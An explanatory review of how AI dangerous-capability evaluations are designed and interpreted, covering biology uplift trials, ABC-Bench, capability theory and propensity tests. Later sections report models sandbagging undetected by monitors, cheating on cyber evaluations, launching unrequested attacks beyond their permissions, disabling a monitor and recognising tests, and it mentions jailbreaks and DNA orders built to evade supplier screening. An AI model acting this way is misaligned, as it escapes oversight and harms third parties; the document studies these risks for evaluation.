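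The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

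There were signs of a modest benefit on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was statistically significant, but the analysis is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment. The group with AI models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

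Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after the main result was uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a registered outcome would have been.

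The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected, a rise in success rates from 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it. Success rates were much lower than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a completion rate of about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

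The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models often gave them wrong sequences or reagents. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Sixty per cent uploaded images to the models, but people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. For a task such as judging whether cells look healthy, watching somebody do it may be better than reading about it.

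### Why studies on paper find more uplift

Studies without a laboratory have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. (This is not the Zhang who studied developers' policies.) With AI models, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

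The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a written test, a novice can do well by passing on the model's answer, and may do worse by changing it. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's instructions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) compares this study with Hong and colleagues' trial and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

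A study that CSIS describes falls between the two. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would correspond to 54% of the other group, a success rate 2.7 times as high rather than 4.7. The non-experts also only had to write the protocol, and Hong and colleagues' participants show how much can go wrong after that.

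None of these results establishes what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues' participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Since then, models have improved, specialised biology tools have appeared, and people have had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The September review cites work showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Errors in the models' advice, one reason for the weak result in 2025, have therefore been removed as an obstacle, but it would take another trial to find out how many novices could follow better advice.

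### A single measure of uplift

These studies report completion rates, accuracy and odds, which makes them hard to compare. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a common measure, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI).

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The paper also recommends testing the model alone. Evaluators can then divide the performance of people with AI by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. A result below 1 means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, as often happened in Zhang and colleagues' study.

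Published values of U vary, even for one model. When Anthropic tested how well people could draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1. In a later round of the same kind of task, the same model's ratio was 1.5 and not statistically significant. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a ratio of 1.15 on research tasks related to biological threats. Another study, in which 15 teams planned attacks, found 0.94.

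The ratio is easy to understand, but its size depends heavily on how well people do without AI. In Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so U could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everybody with AI had succeeded. On a very hard task, if nobody succeeds without the model and one person succeeds with it, U is infinite. The paper treats an infinite ratio as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new ability, which deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But in a trial with about 75 people in each group, one success against none could easily be luck. The ratio therefore needs to appear beside the raw scores and a confidence interval, which the paper also asks developers to publish.

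Missing a dangerous effect would be worse than a false alarm, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold increase (U = 5). If that threshold is right, Hong and colleagues' trial gave fairly clear evidence that the effect of the models it tested was too small to matter, because the confidence interval for its main outcome ends at 2.62. If a doubling would be dangerous, the trial was inconclusive. Evaluators need to choose the threshold before they see the data.

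Trials also take months, and new models come out much faster than that. The paper suggests using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to U. Developers could then predict uplift from each new model's scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. There is little data for this so far, because the earlier studies the paper lists give only nine values of U, from several different tasks.

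### Testing biology agents

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three agent tasks in biology. The agents had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a longer sequence, design fragments that would get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and write a program for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, all of whom also had at least two years of experience with the Python programming language. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. A score of 1 means that a submission met every criterion:

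| Task | Experts' average | Range of models' averages | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Getting past order checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the order checks, that can be true only of the four models with a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Scores on the fragment task exclude refusals, so Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score despite refusing more than half of the samples. Without access to low-refusal versions, evaluators could not tell what these models would do for someone who got around the refusals.

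The experts' scores probably understate their ability in biology. The tasks required them to write code, and some lost marks for programming errors. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting future experts use their usual tools. The comparison shows that the agents are good at this kind of computer work, but the size of their lead is less certain.

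Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs, and a human assistant loaded them and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. A novice with such a robot would need less manual skill for this step, so a lack of skill that stops people at an ordinary laboratory bench might not stop them when they use a robot.

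In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants struggled with DNA assembly because the models gave them wrong sequences. Yet Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models available to them, scored 0.96 on fragment design in ABC-Bench. The two tasks are not identical, and the participants could choose among many models. But the difference suggests that some of their difficulty came from how they used the models, since the agent in ABC-Bench could run biology software and check its own designs. Even with 2025 models, novices might have done better with an agent like that.

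## When do test results show that a model has, or lacks, a capability?

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score of 1 for designing DNA fragments in ABC-Bench, but that score left out the requests it refused. If refusals counted as failures, it would have scored below 0.5. To choose between these figures, an evaluator has to decide what it means for a model to have a capability.

### Succeeding if it tried

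In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On this account, a refusal is not a failed attempt, so the score of 1 is the better guide to what Claude Opus 4.6 can do, as long as the requests it refused were not harder than the ones it accepted.

Under their full definition, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which its attempts reliably succeed across many versions of the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists such conditions, along with the model's exact version and any limit on computation or queries. A claim that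 a model "cannot find software vulnerabilities" means little without these details, because the same model might fail in one short answer and succeed with a debugger and a day to work. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) goes further by defining a capability as what a system can achieve with a given amount of computational work and outside information.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A virologist who misjudges a dish of cells in poor light has not lost her expertise. Harding and Sharadin apply the same distinction to models. A "jailbreak" prompt, which gets around safety training, can make a model answer a question it has just refused, without any change to the model itself. They argue that safety training mostly affects how often a model attempts harmful tasks, and does little to reduce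 its chance of success when it does attempt them. One piece of their evidence is that a little further training undoes safety training.

When a first screen gives two models the same prompt, the prompt may suit one better than the other. Harding and Sharadin would compare the two models, each under the conditions in which it does best. This is a fairer test of competence, but it requires evaluators to put effort into eliciting the best performance from both models, including the older one.

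### How can an evaluator tell whether a model tried?

An outright refusal is easy to recognise, but in other cases it is harder to tell whether a language model is attempting a task, because it is unclear whether such models have intentions at all. Harding and Sharadin avoid that question by testing behaviour. If a model is attempting a task, its answer should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

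Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, it should answer 58 when the user changes 23 to 24, and still answer 57 when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told it to answer 57 to everything, the original answer would be correct only by coincidence. Changing 23 to 24 would reveal this, because the model would still answer 57.

This test works less well when a model deliberately underperforms. A model might add correctly but always report the sum plus one. Its answers would change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it would appear to be trying to add, yet every answer would be wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the score would conclude that the model could not add. Reading the answers would expose this trick, but a more capable model could make its mistakes look natural. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour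 alone cannot always show which explanation of an output is best, and that evaluators may need to examine the model's internal computation.

The word "tried" causes another difficulty. Harding and Sharadin consider a hypothetical model whose safety training works so well that no prompt could ever get it to attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to call it capable. They could amend their account to count only what the model can bring about through actions it has a real probability of taking.

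### Why a success counts for more than a failure

The definition requires only that the model reliably succeed in one set of conditions, so evaluators can show that a model has a capability by finding such a set. To show that it lacks the capability, they would have to know that it fails in all conditions, including with prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet.

If a model gives the novice useless advice about the failed experiment, it may not know enough virology. But the prompt may also have been poor, safety training may have made the answer vague, the photograph may have been too blurred to use, or the model may have held back on purpose. Other possible causes, according to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), are random variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer. The paper recommends checking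 whether the model fails consistently across a group of similar items before concluding that it lacks a capability.

Evaluators can sometimes find the cause of a failure by doing part of the task for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, compares how a model performs on its own with how it performs when given the correct results of earlier steps. If a model fails with a novice's photograph but succeeds with a virologist's description of it, the obstacle was reading the image, not troubleshooting. A novice might get around this by using another model to describe the photograph.

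Multiple-choice tests can catch crude forms of deliberate underperformance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and gives 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A model that scored 10 would probably know many of the answers and be avoiding them, unless the answer key was wrong. But the test would not catch a model that aimed for 25. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model briefly on similar tasks. This technically creates a new model, but Harding and Sharadin argue that if it succeeds after very little training, the original model probably had the ability already.

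### When a success is not valid

A model that lacks a capability can still pass a test for it because of leaked answers, a faulty scorer or luck. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. They also describe BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples that researchers wrote so that the shortcuts would give wrong answers.

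Evaluators usually deal with leaked test questions by writing new ones, but memorised answers can still be dangerous. If a model has memorised the solution to a novice's exact problem, the novice gets the same help as if the model had worked it out. Memorisation mainly weakens the evidence that the model could help with problems it has not seen.

Sunehag uses two terms to describe faulty scorers. A test is sound if every answer that passes it also achieves the real goal, and complete if every answer that achieves the goal also passes. A model that passes a sound test has therefore achieved the goal. If no input gets a model to pass a complete test within some budget, the model cannot achieve the goal within that budget either.

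Real tests often lack one of these properties. A program that stores the answers to the cases in a software test will pass the test but may fail on everything else, so the test is not sound. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, so they were not complete, and failing them showed little about a model's programming ability.

A plausible pass rate does not show that the scorer judges individual runs correctly. Sunehag shows that the pass rate differs from the true success rate by the share of runs that wrongly pass minus the share that wrongly fail. If 15% of runs wrongly pass and another 15% wrongly fail, the pass rate equals the true success rate even though the scorer has misjudged 30% of the runs.

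### What repeated failures rule out

Evaluators can reduce the role of luck by repeating a test. But even a long run of failures leaves room for a low success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 26% after 10 failures in 10 attempts, and about 3% after 100 failures in 100 attempts. When all n attempts fail and n is large, the bound is close to 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, uses this approximation to decide when a task is effectively impossible for a model. After 128 failures in 128 attempts, the bound is about 2.3%.

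That may be a reasonable convention in a study of training, but it would not be safe to treat a dangerous task as impossible on the same evidence. If the true success rate were at the 3% bound, the evaluator would have had a 5% chance of seeing 100 straight failures, and an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker had at most a 5% chance of any success, the evaluator would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

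Someone attacking a computer system may be able to run thousands of attempts automatically and see immediately when one works, but a novice trying to produce a virus might need weeks for each attempt and not know whether it had worked. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If all 100 attempts used a poor prompt, the success rate with a better prompt could be far above 3%.

An average pass rate can hide this difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates the tasks a model solves on every attempt from those it solves at least once. Suppose two models each make four attempts at ten tasks:

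| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Six tasks solved four times each, four never solved | Six tasks solved three times each, three solved twice, one never solved |
| Average pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved every time | 6 | 0 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 6 | 9 |

A company that wanted a dependable assistant would prefer Model A. An attacker who could retry and check the results might prefer Model B, because it can do three more of the tasks. Better reliability would still help the attacker, who would need fewer attempts. In an example from Sunehag, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds on 40% needs five.

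### Inferring ability from a pattern of results

Comparing results across tasks of different kinds and difficulties can reveal more than a set of attempts at similar tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a system that solves mazes. A score of 80% could mean that the system is good at mazes or that the mazes were easy. A finding that it reliably solves mazes up to a certain size is more useful, because it describes the system and would still hold if the evaluator switched to easier mazes.

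Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, takes difficulty into account. In a common version, the probability that a model answers question i correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(aᵢθ − bᵢ))),

where θ is the model's ability, bᵢ sets the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a = 1 and b = 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, a model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance, and a model with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance. If a = 3 and b = 6, the chances become 5%, 50% and 95%. This sharper question is much better for finding out whether a model's ability is above or below 2, which is what an evaluator needs near a capability threshold.

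Evaluators usually estimate the difficulty of test items from the results of many models. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, object that adding new models can then change an old model's estimated ability, even though the old model hasn't changed. That would be a problem for a threshold meant to stay fixed.

Their alternative, triangulation, estimates several abilities of a single system from its own results. For example, a simulated agent that has to find a reward hidden behind a wall must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight, remember where it is, and navigate to it. If the agent fails, it could lack any of these abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, it probably does not understand that hidden objects still exist.

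Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of understanding hidden objects, a 50% chance of having a good memory and a 50% chance of navigating well, each independent of the others. An agent with all three abilities succeeds 90% of the time, and any other agent always fails. After one failure, the probability that the agent doesn't understand hidden objects rises from 50% to 56%. If other tests had already shown that the agent was 95% likely to have a good memory and 95% likely to navigate well, the same failure would raise that probability from 50% to 84%.

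Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks. They estimated each agent's navigation and eyesight, any preference for left or right, and how much of its performance was unexplained noise. Some agents with middling results were noticeably better at navigating than at seeing, or the reverse, which an average score would hide. The best agent succeeded 99% of the time, so its estimated abilities were at the top of what the tasks could measure, and its true abilities could have been higher.

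The estimates depend on how the evaluator assumes abilities combine. Burden and colleagues multiplied navigation by eyesight, because moving well is no use to an agent that cannot see the reward. Adding them would make more sense if strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another. The choice also affects how precise the estimates can be. In simulations for *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the average error for one ability was 0.42 on a logarithmic scale when strengths could make up for weaknesses, but 0.26 when performance depended more on the weakest ability.

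Evaluators can also look at how a model reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that transcripts from benchmarks that are now too easy still contain information about capability, and that comparing transcripts in pairs was the best way to extract it. In some domains, the model's reasoning and tool use contained this information, and its messages added none. An outside evaluator who receives only the messages may therefore miss the most useful evidence.

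### Does every score presuppose a theory?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating any score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Taking an ordinary average, for example, assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random, so that they cancel out over many questions. But models are sensitive to phrasing, settings and earlier conversation, and these effects need not cancel out. The same team usually writes all the questions in a benchmark, with one phrasing for each. If a model handles that team's style badly, adding more questions in the same style will not correct the score.

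Some of the theories that Jo and Wilson describe include a slip probability, the chance of failing despite having the required skills, and a guess probability, the chance of succeeding without them. Evaluators can use these to calculate how much more evidence a success provides than a failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a skill. If it has the skill, it refuses or slips 60% of the time, and if it lacks the skill, it succeeds by luck 1% of the time. One success raises the probability that it has the skill to 98%, whereas one failure lowers it only to 38%.

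If the slips are independent, ten failures in a row bring the probability that the model has the skill below 1%. If the 60% is instead the chance that safety training makes the model refuse every request of this kind, ten failures leave that probability at about 40%, because the later refusals add almost no evidence beyond the first. An evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would then be nearly certain that the model lacked the skill.

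Jo and Wilson tested how much such assumptions matter in practice. They gave seven open-source models eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question, and analysed the results under four theories. Simple averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but item response theory required fewer questions and distinguished between some models that the averages could not. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions.

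Larger differences appeared when Jo and Wilson estimated separate skills. Under one theory, poor results on movie recommendations could only mean weak social reasoning. Another theory included a lack of world knowledge as a possible cause, and under it the same answers led to markedly higher estimates of the models' social reasoning. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that the experiment cannot show which theory is right, and they chose the list of skills themselves. But it shows that a developer could use the same test results to report a model as weak or fairly strong in some skill, depending on the theory chosen.

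Jo and Wilson argue that a benchmark needs a theory even if its scores predict what happens after release. They accept that prediction matters most, but say a theory makes clear what the scores are supposed to predict. Evaluators also have few real cases of catastrophic misuse to check their predictions against, so they have to rely more on theory than someone predicting customer satisfaction would.

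### Acting without a clear answer

When a model is near a capability threshold, the evidence often doesn't establish whether it has the capability. Developers still have to decide which safeguards to use, and one option is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI did this in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the system card, this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and it did so as a precaution. OpenAI was also describing the limits of its evidence in August, when it said it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. It made that statement before the further testing that led to the September rating.

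Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. The judgement on CB-2 is harder to support because it requires evidence that an ability is absent. Evaluators also cannot write an ordinary benchmark for inventing a new weapon. Harding and Sharadin consider some abilities, including scientific discovery and the design of new pathogens, unsuitable for any benchmark with answers fixed in advance. A verdict on CB-2 must therefore rely heavily on expert judgement and on how hard the evaluators tried to bring the ability out.

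The main argument for precaution is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. If it would do 50 times as much, restricting a model leads to less expected harm whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. The case for caution is stronger if a developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back if better elicitation later reveals a dangerous capability.

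However, nobody knows precisely how likely the damage is or how large it would be, and a large enough estimate of the damage would justify restricting almost any model. The restrictions also affect legitimate users. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so people defending a network lose some of the help that attackers would want.

Precautionary ratings also make it harder to interpret a developer's record. If one model is rated High because it succeeded in realistic tests and another because its tests were inconclusive, the shared label hides a large difference in evidence. A developer that has already installed the safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial that would establish whether the model has the capability. Developers could reduce both problems by publishing the reason for each rating and the test result that would lead them to lower it.

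## How does inferring a capability differ from inferring behaviour, safeguards or risk?

Suppose evaluators have shown that a model can break into a company's network. Its developer still needs to know whether the model might do so unprompted, whether the safeguards would stop a criminal who asked for it, how much better the criminal would do with the model's help, and how much extra harm to expect. These questions need different evidence:

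| Inference | Question | Test conditions | Main evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do it? | Safeguards off, best available prompts and tools | A reliable, valid success | Taking a refusal for inability |
| Propensity | How often does it do it? | Ordinary tasks and prompts | Frequency over many runs | Taking good behaviour in a test for normal behaviour |
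| Strength of safeguards | How hard is it to get past them? | Safeguards on, attackers who adapt | Successful bypasses and the effort they took | Taking failed attacks for proof of safety |
| Causal uplift | How much better do people do because of the model? | Comparable people with and without it | The difference between the groups | Taking the model's own score for the help it gives |
| Real-world risk | How much extra harm is likely? | No single test | All of the above, plus estimates of who would attack and what else stands in their way | Taking a result in a simulation for a forecast |

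Tests of capability and propensity need almost opposite conditions. Evaluators testing capability look for the prompt and tools that work best. A prompt designed to bring out the behaviour would distort a propensity test, which is meant to measure how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use.

Rare behaviour can still matter. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had the model redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitor. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 such cases. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

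### Attacks on request and attacks nobody requested

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI told the models to take control of the company's research systems and left them to work out how, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

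AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond to the attack. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network from within than that they can break into one. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI considers the results a minimum, because the models' novel methods suggest that they could do more.

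The models were following instructions, so these results don't show whether they would attack anything on their own initiative. AISI had studied that in September by giving GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Nobody asked the model to attack anything online, but in 29.2% of runs it completed an attack on outside software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Other AI models simulated the outside systems, so no real system was at risk.

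The 29.2% applies only to this kind of situation. In earlier results that AISI supplied for the system card, GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions excluded internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). A capability claim would still hold after such a change, because a model that can carry out an attack can still do so when told not to.

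Completing an attack also takes ability, so the September figures partly measure ability. The security company Irregular assigned the two models a set of attack scenarios, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate in AISI's test may therefore come from attacks that it started but could not finish. Counting attempts separately from completed attacks would help distinguish the two explanations.

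OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. The company took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a second, easier target that the models had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this second target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although it does penalise cheating during training. Either study alone would be misleading about which model generally stays within its limits. Neither model does so in every situation, so a developer needs to test the situations that its users will create.

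Unrequested attacks also happen outside simulations. In one cybersecurity evaluation that AISI ran 122 times with several models, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Willison, a software developer, finds this unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The evaluation shows that such behaviour can reach real targets, but the rate of 10 in 122 doesn't estimate how often it would happen with those filters on.

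### When too much is as bad as too little

On an item response curve, a model's chance of success keeps rising with its ability. Many propensities don't have this relationship with success. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, so a model needs a moderate attitude to risk to choose the best option, the 50% chance of $30.

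Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe this with a bilogistic model, which multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P = S(k(θ − l)) × S(k(u − θ)) ÷ S(kr)²,

where S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). P is the chance of success, θ is how much of the trait the model has, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question, and r is half the width of that range. The term with l is small when the model has too little of the trait, and the term with u is small when it has too much. Dividing by S(kr)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the range.

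The sharpness of the curve is k = a + exp(1/r) − 1, where a is a basic sharpness like the one in an item response curve. This makes the edges steeper when the range is narrow, and keeps the chance of success at each limit close to 50%. For example, suppose θ measures caution, with limits of −3 and 1 and a = 1. A model at −1 always succeeds, and the chance of success falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes an ordinary item response curve, so ability is the special case in which a higher level never lowers the chance of success.

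The same idea could apply to persistence. An agent with too little persistence gives up at the first error, while one with too much may look for a way around a security restriction. The tendency to attack outsiders is simpler, since less of it is always better.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four traits: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each trait they wrote about 250 questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would probably reflect the trait rather than a lack of ability. They gave the questions to twelve models, with instructions that pushed each model towards one extreme or the other to varying degrees, and then estimated the value of θ that best explained each model's answers.

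The estimates usually followed the instructions. The correlation between the requested level and the measured level was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait. The exception was extraversion, for which only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. The models also differed when they were given no instructions. Llama 3.2, for instance, scored −2.79 on a scale that the researchers labelled from −3 to 3, which indicates a strong inclination to take risks.

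Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained one program to predict this from the abilities each question requires, and a second that also used the question's range for each propensity. On six existing benchmarks, they measured how often each program ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. When the programs had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities made almost no difference (+0.0015). On a benchmark left out of training, adding them raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved the predictions for 10 of the 12 models.

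That gain is statistically significant but small. The benchmarks were ordinary tests such as law school admission questions, where a model's propensities may matter little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more for agents working on long tasks, but they have not tested this.

In October 2026 an overlapping team published a larger set of questions in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), with 8,376 items covering 28 propensities. Some of these propensities are obviously connected to safety, such as the need for power and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). One AI model wrote the items, each with an intended range, and another judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%.

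Agreement was lowest on the items meant to separate a neutral model from a slightly biased one, where only about 8% of ranges matched exactly. An evaluator looking for a mild tendency would rely most on those items. Romero and colleagues also point out that the comparison only checks whether the items are consistent with the descriptions used to write them. They have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities, so it is still unknown whether a high score for Machiavellianism would predict manipulative behaviour.

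### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would, or worse if it decides that its targets are simulated and an attack would harm nobody. AISI considers the second possibility the main limitation of its September result. GPT-6 Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes the targets are fake, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated, then exceeded their instructions.

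Recognising a capability test does little by itself to distort the score, because a model that knows a network is simulated still has to break into it. But the score will be too low if the model holds back, or too high if it cheats. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so undetected by the company's monitors. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

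More elicitation can help with a model that holds back, but it cannot fix a propensity test, which measures how a model tends to behave, because it changes the behaviour evaluators are trying to observe. They have to make the test harder to recognise instead, which is difficult with newer models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, the reasoning mentioned that the model might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6%.

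OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks was less obviously a test, but GPT-6 Astra still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original tasks was 0.76%. These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it.

Differences in how often models recognise tests can distort a comparison of their behaviour. Suppose two models misbehave in 4% of runs when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. If one recognises half of its tests and the other 95%, their measured rates will be 2% and 0.2%, even though they would behave identically in ordinary use.

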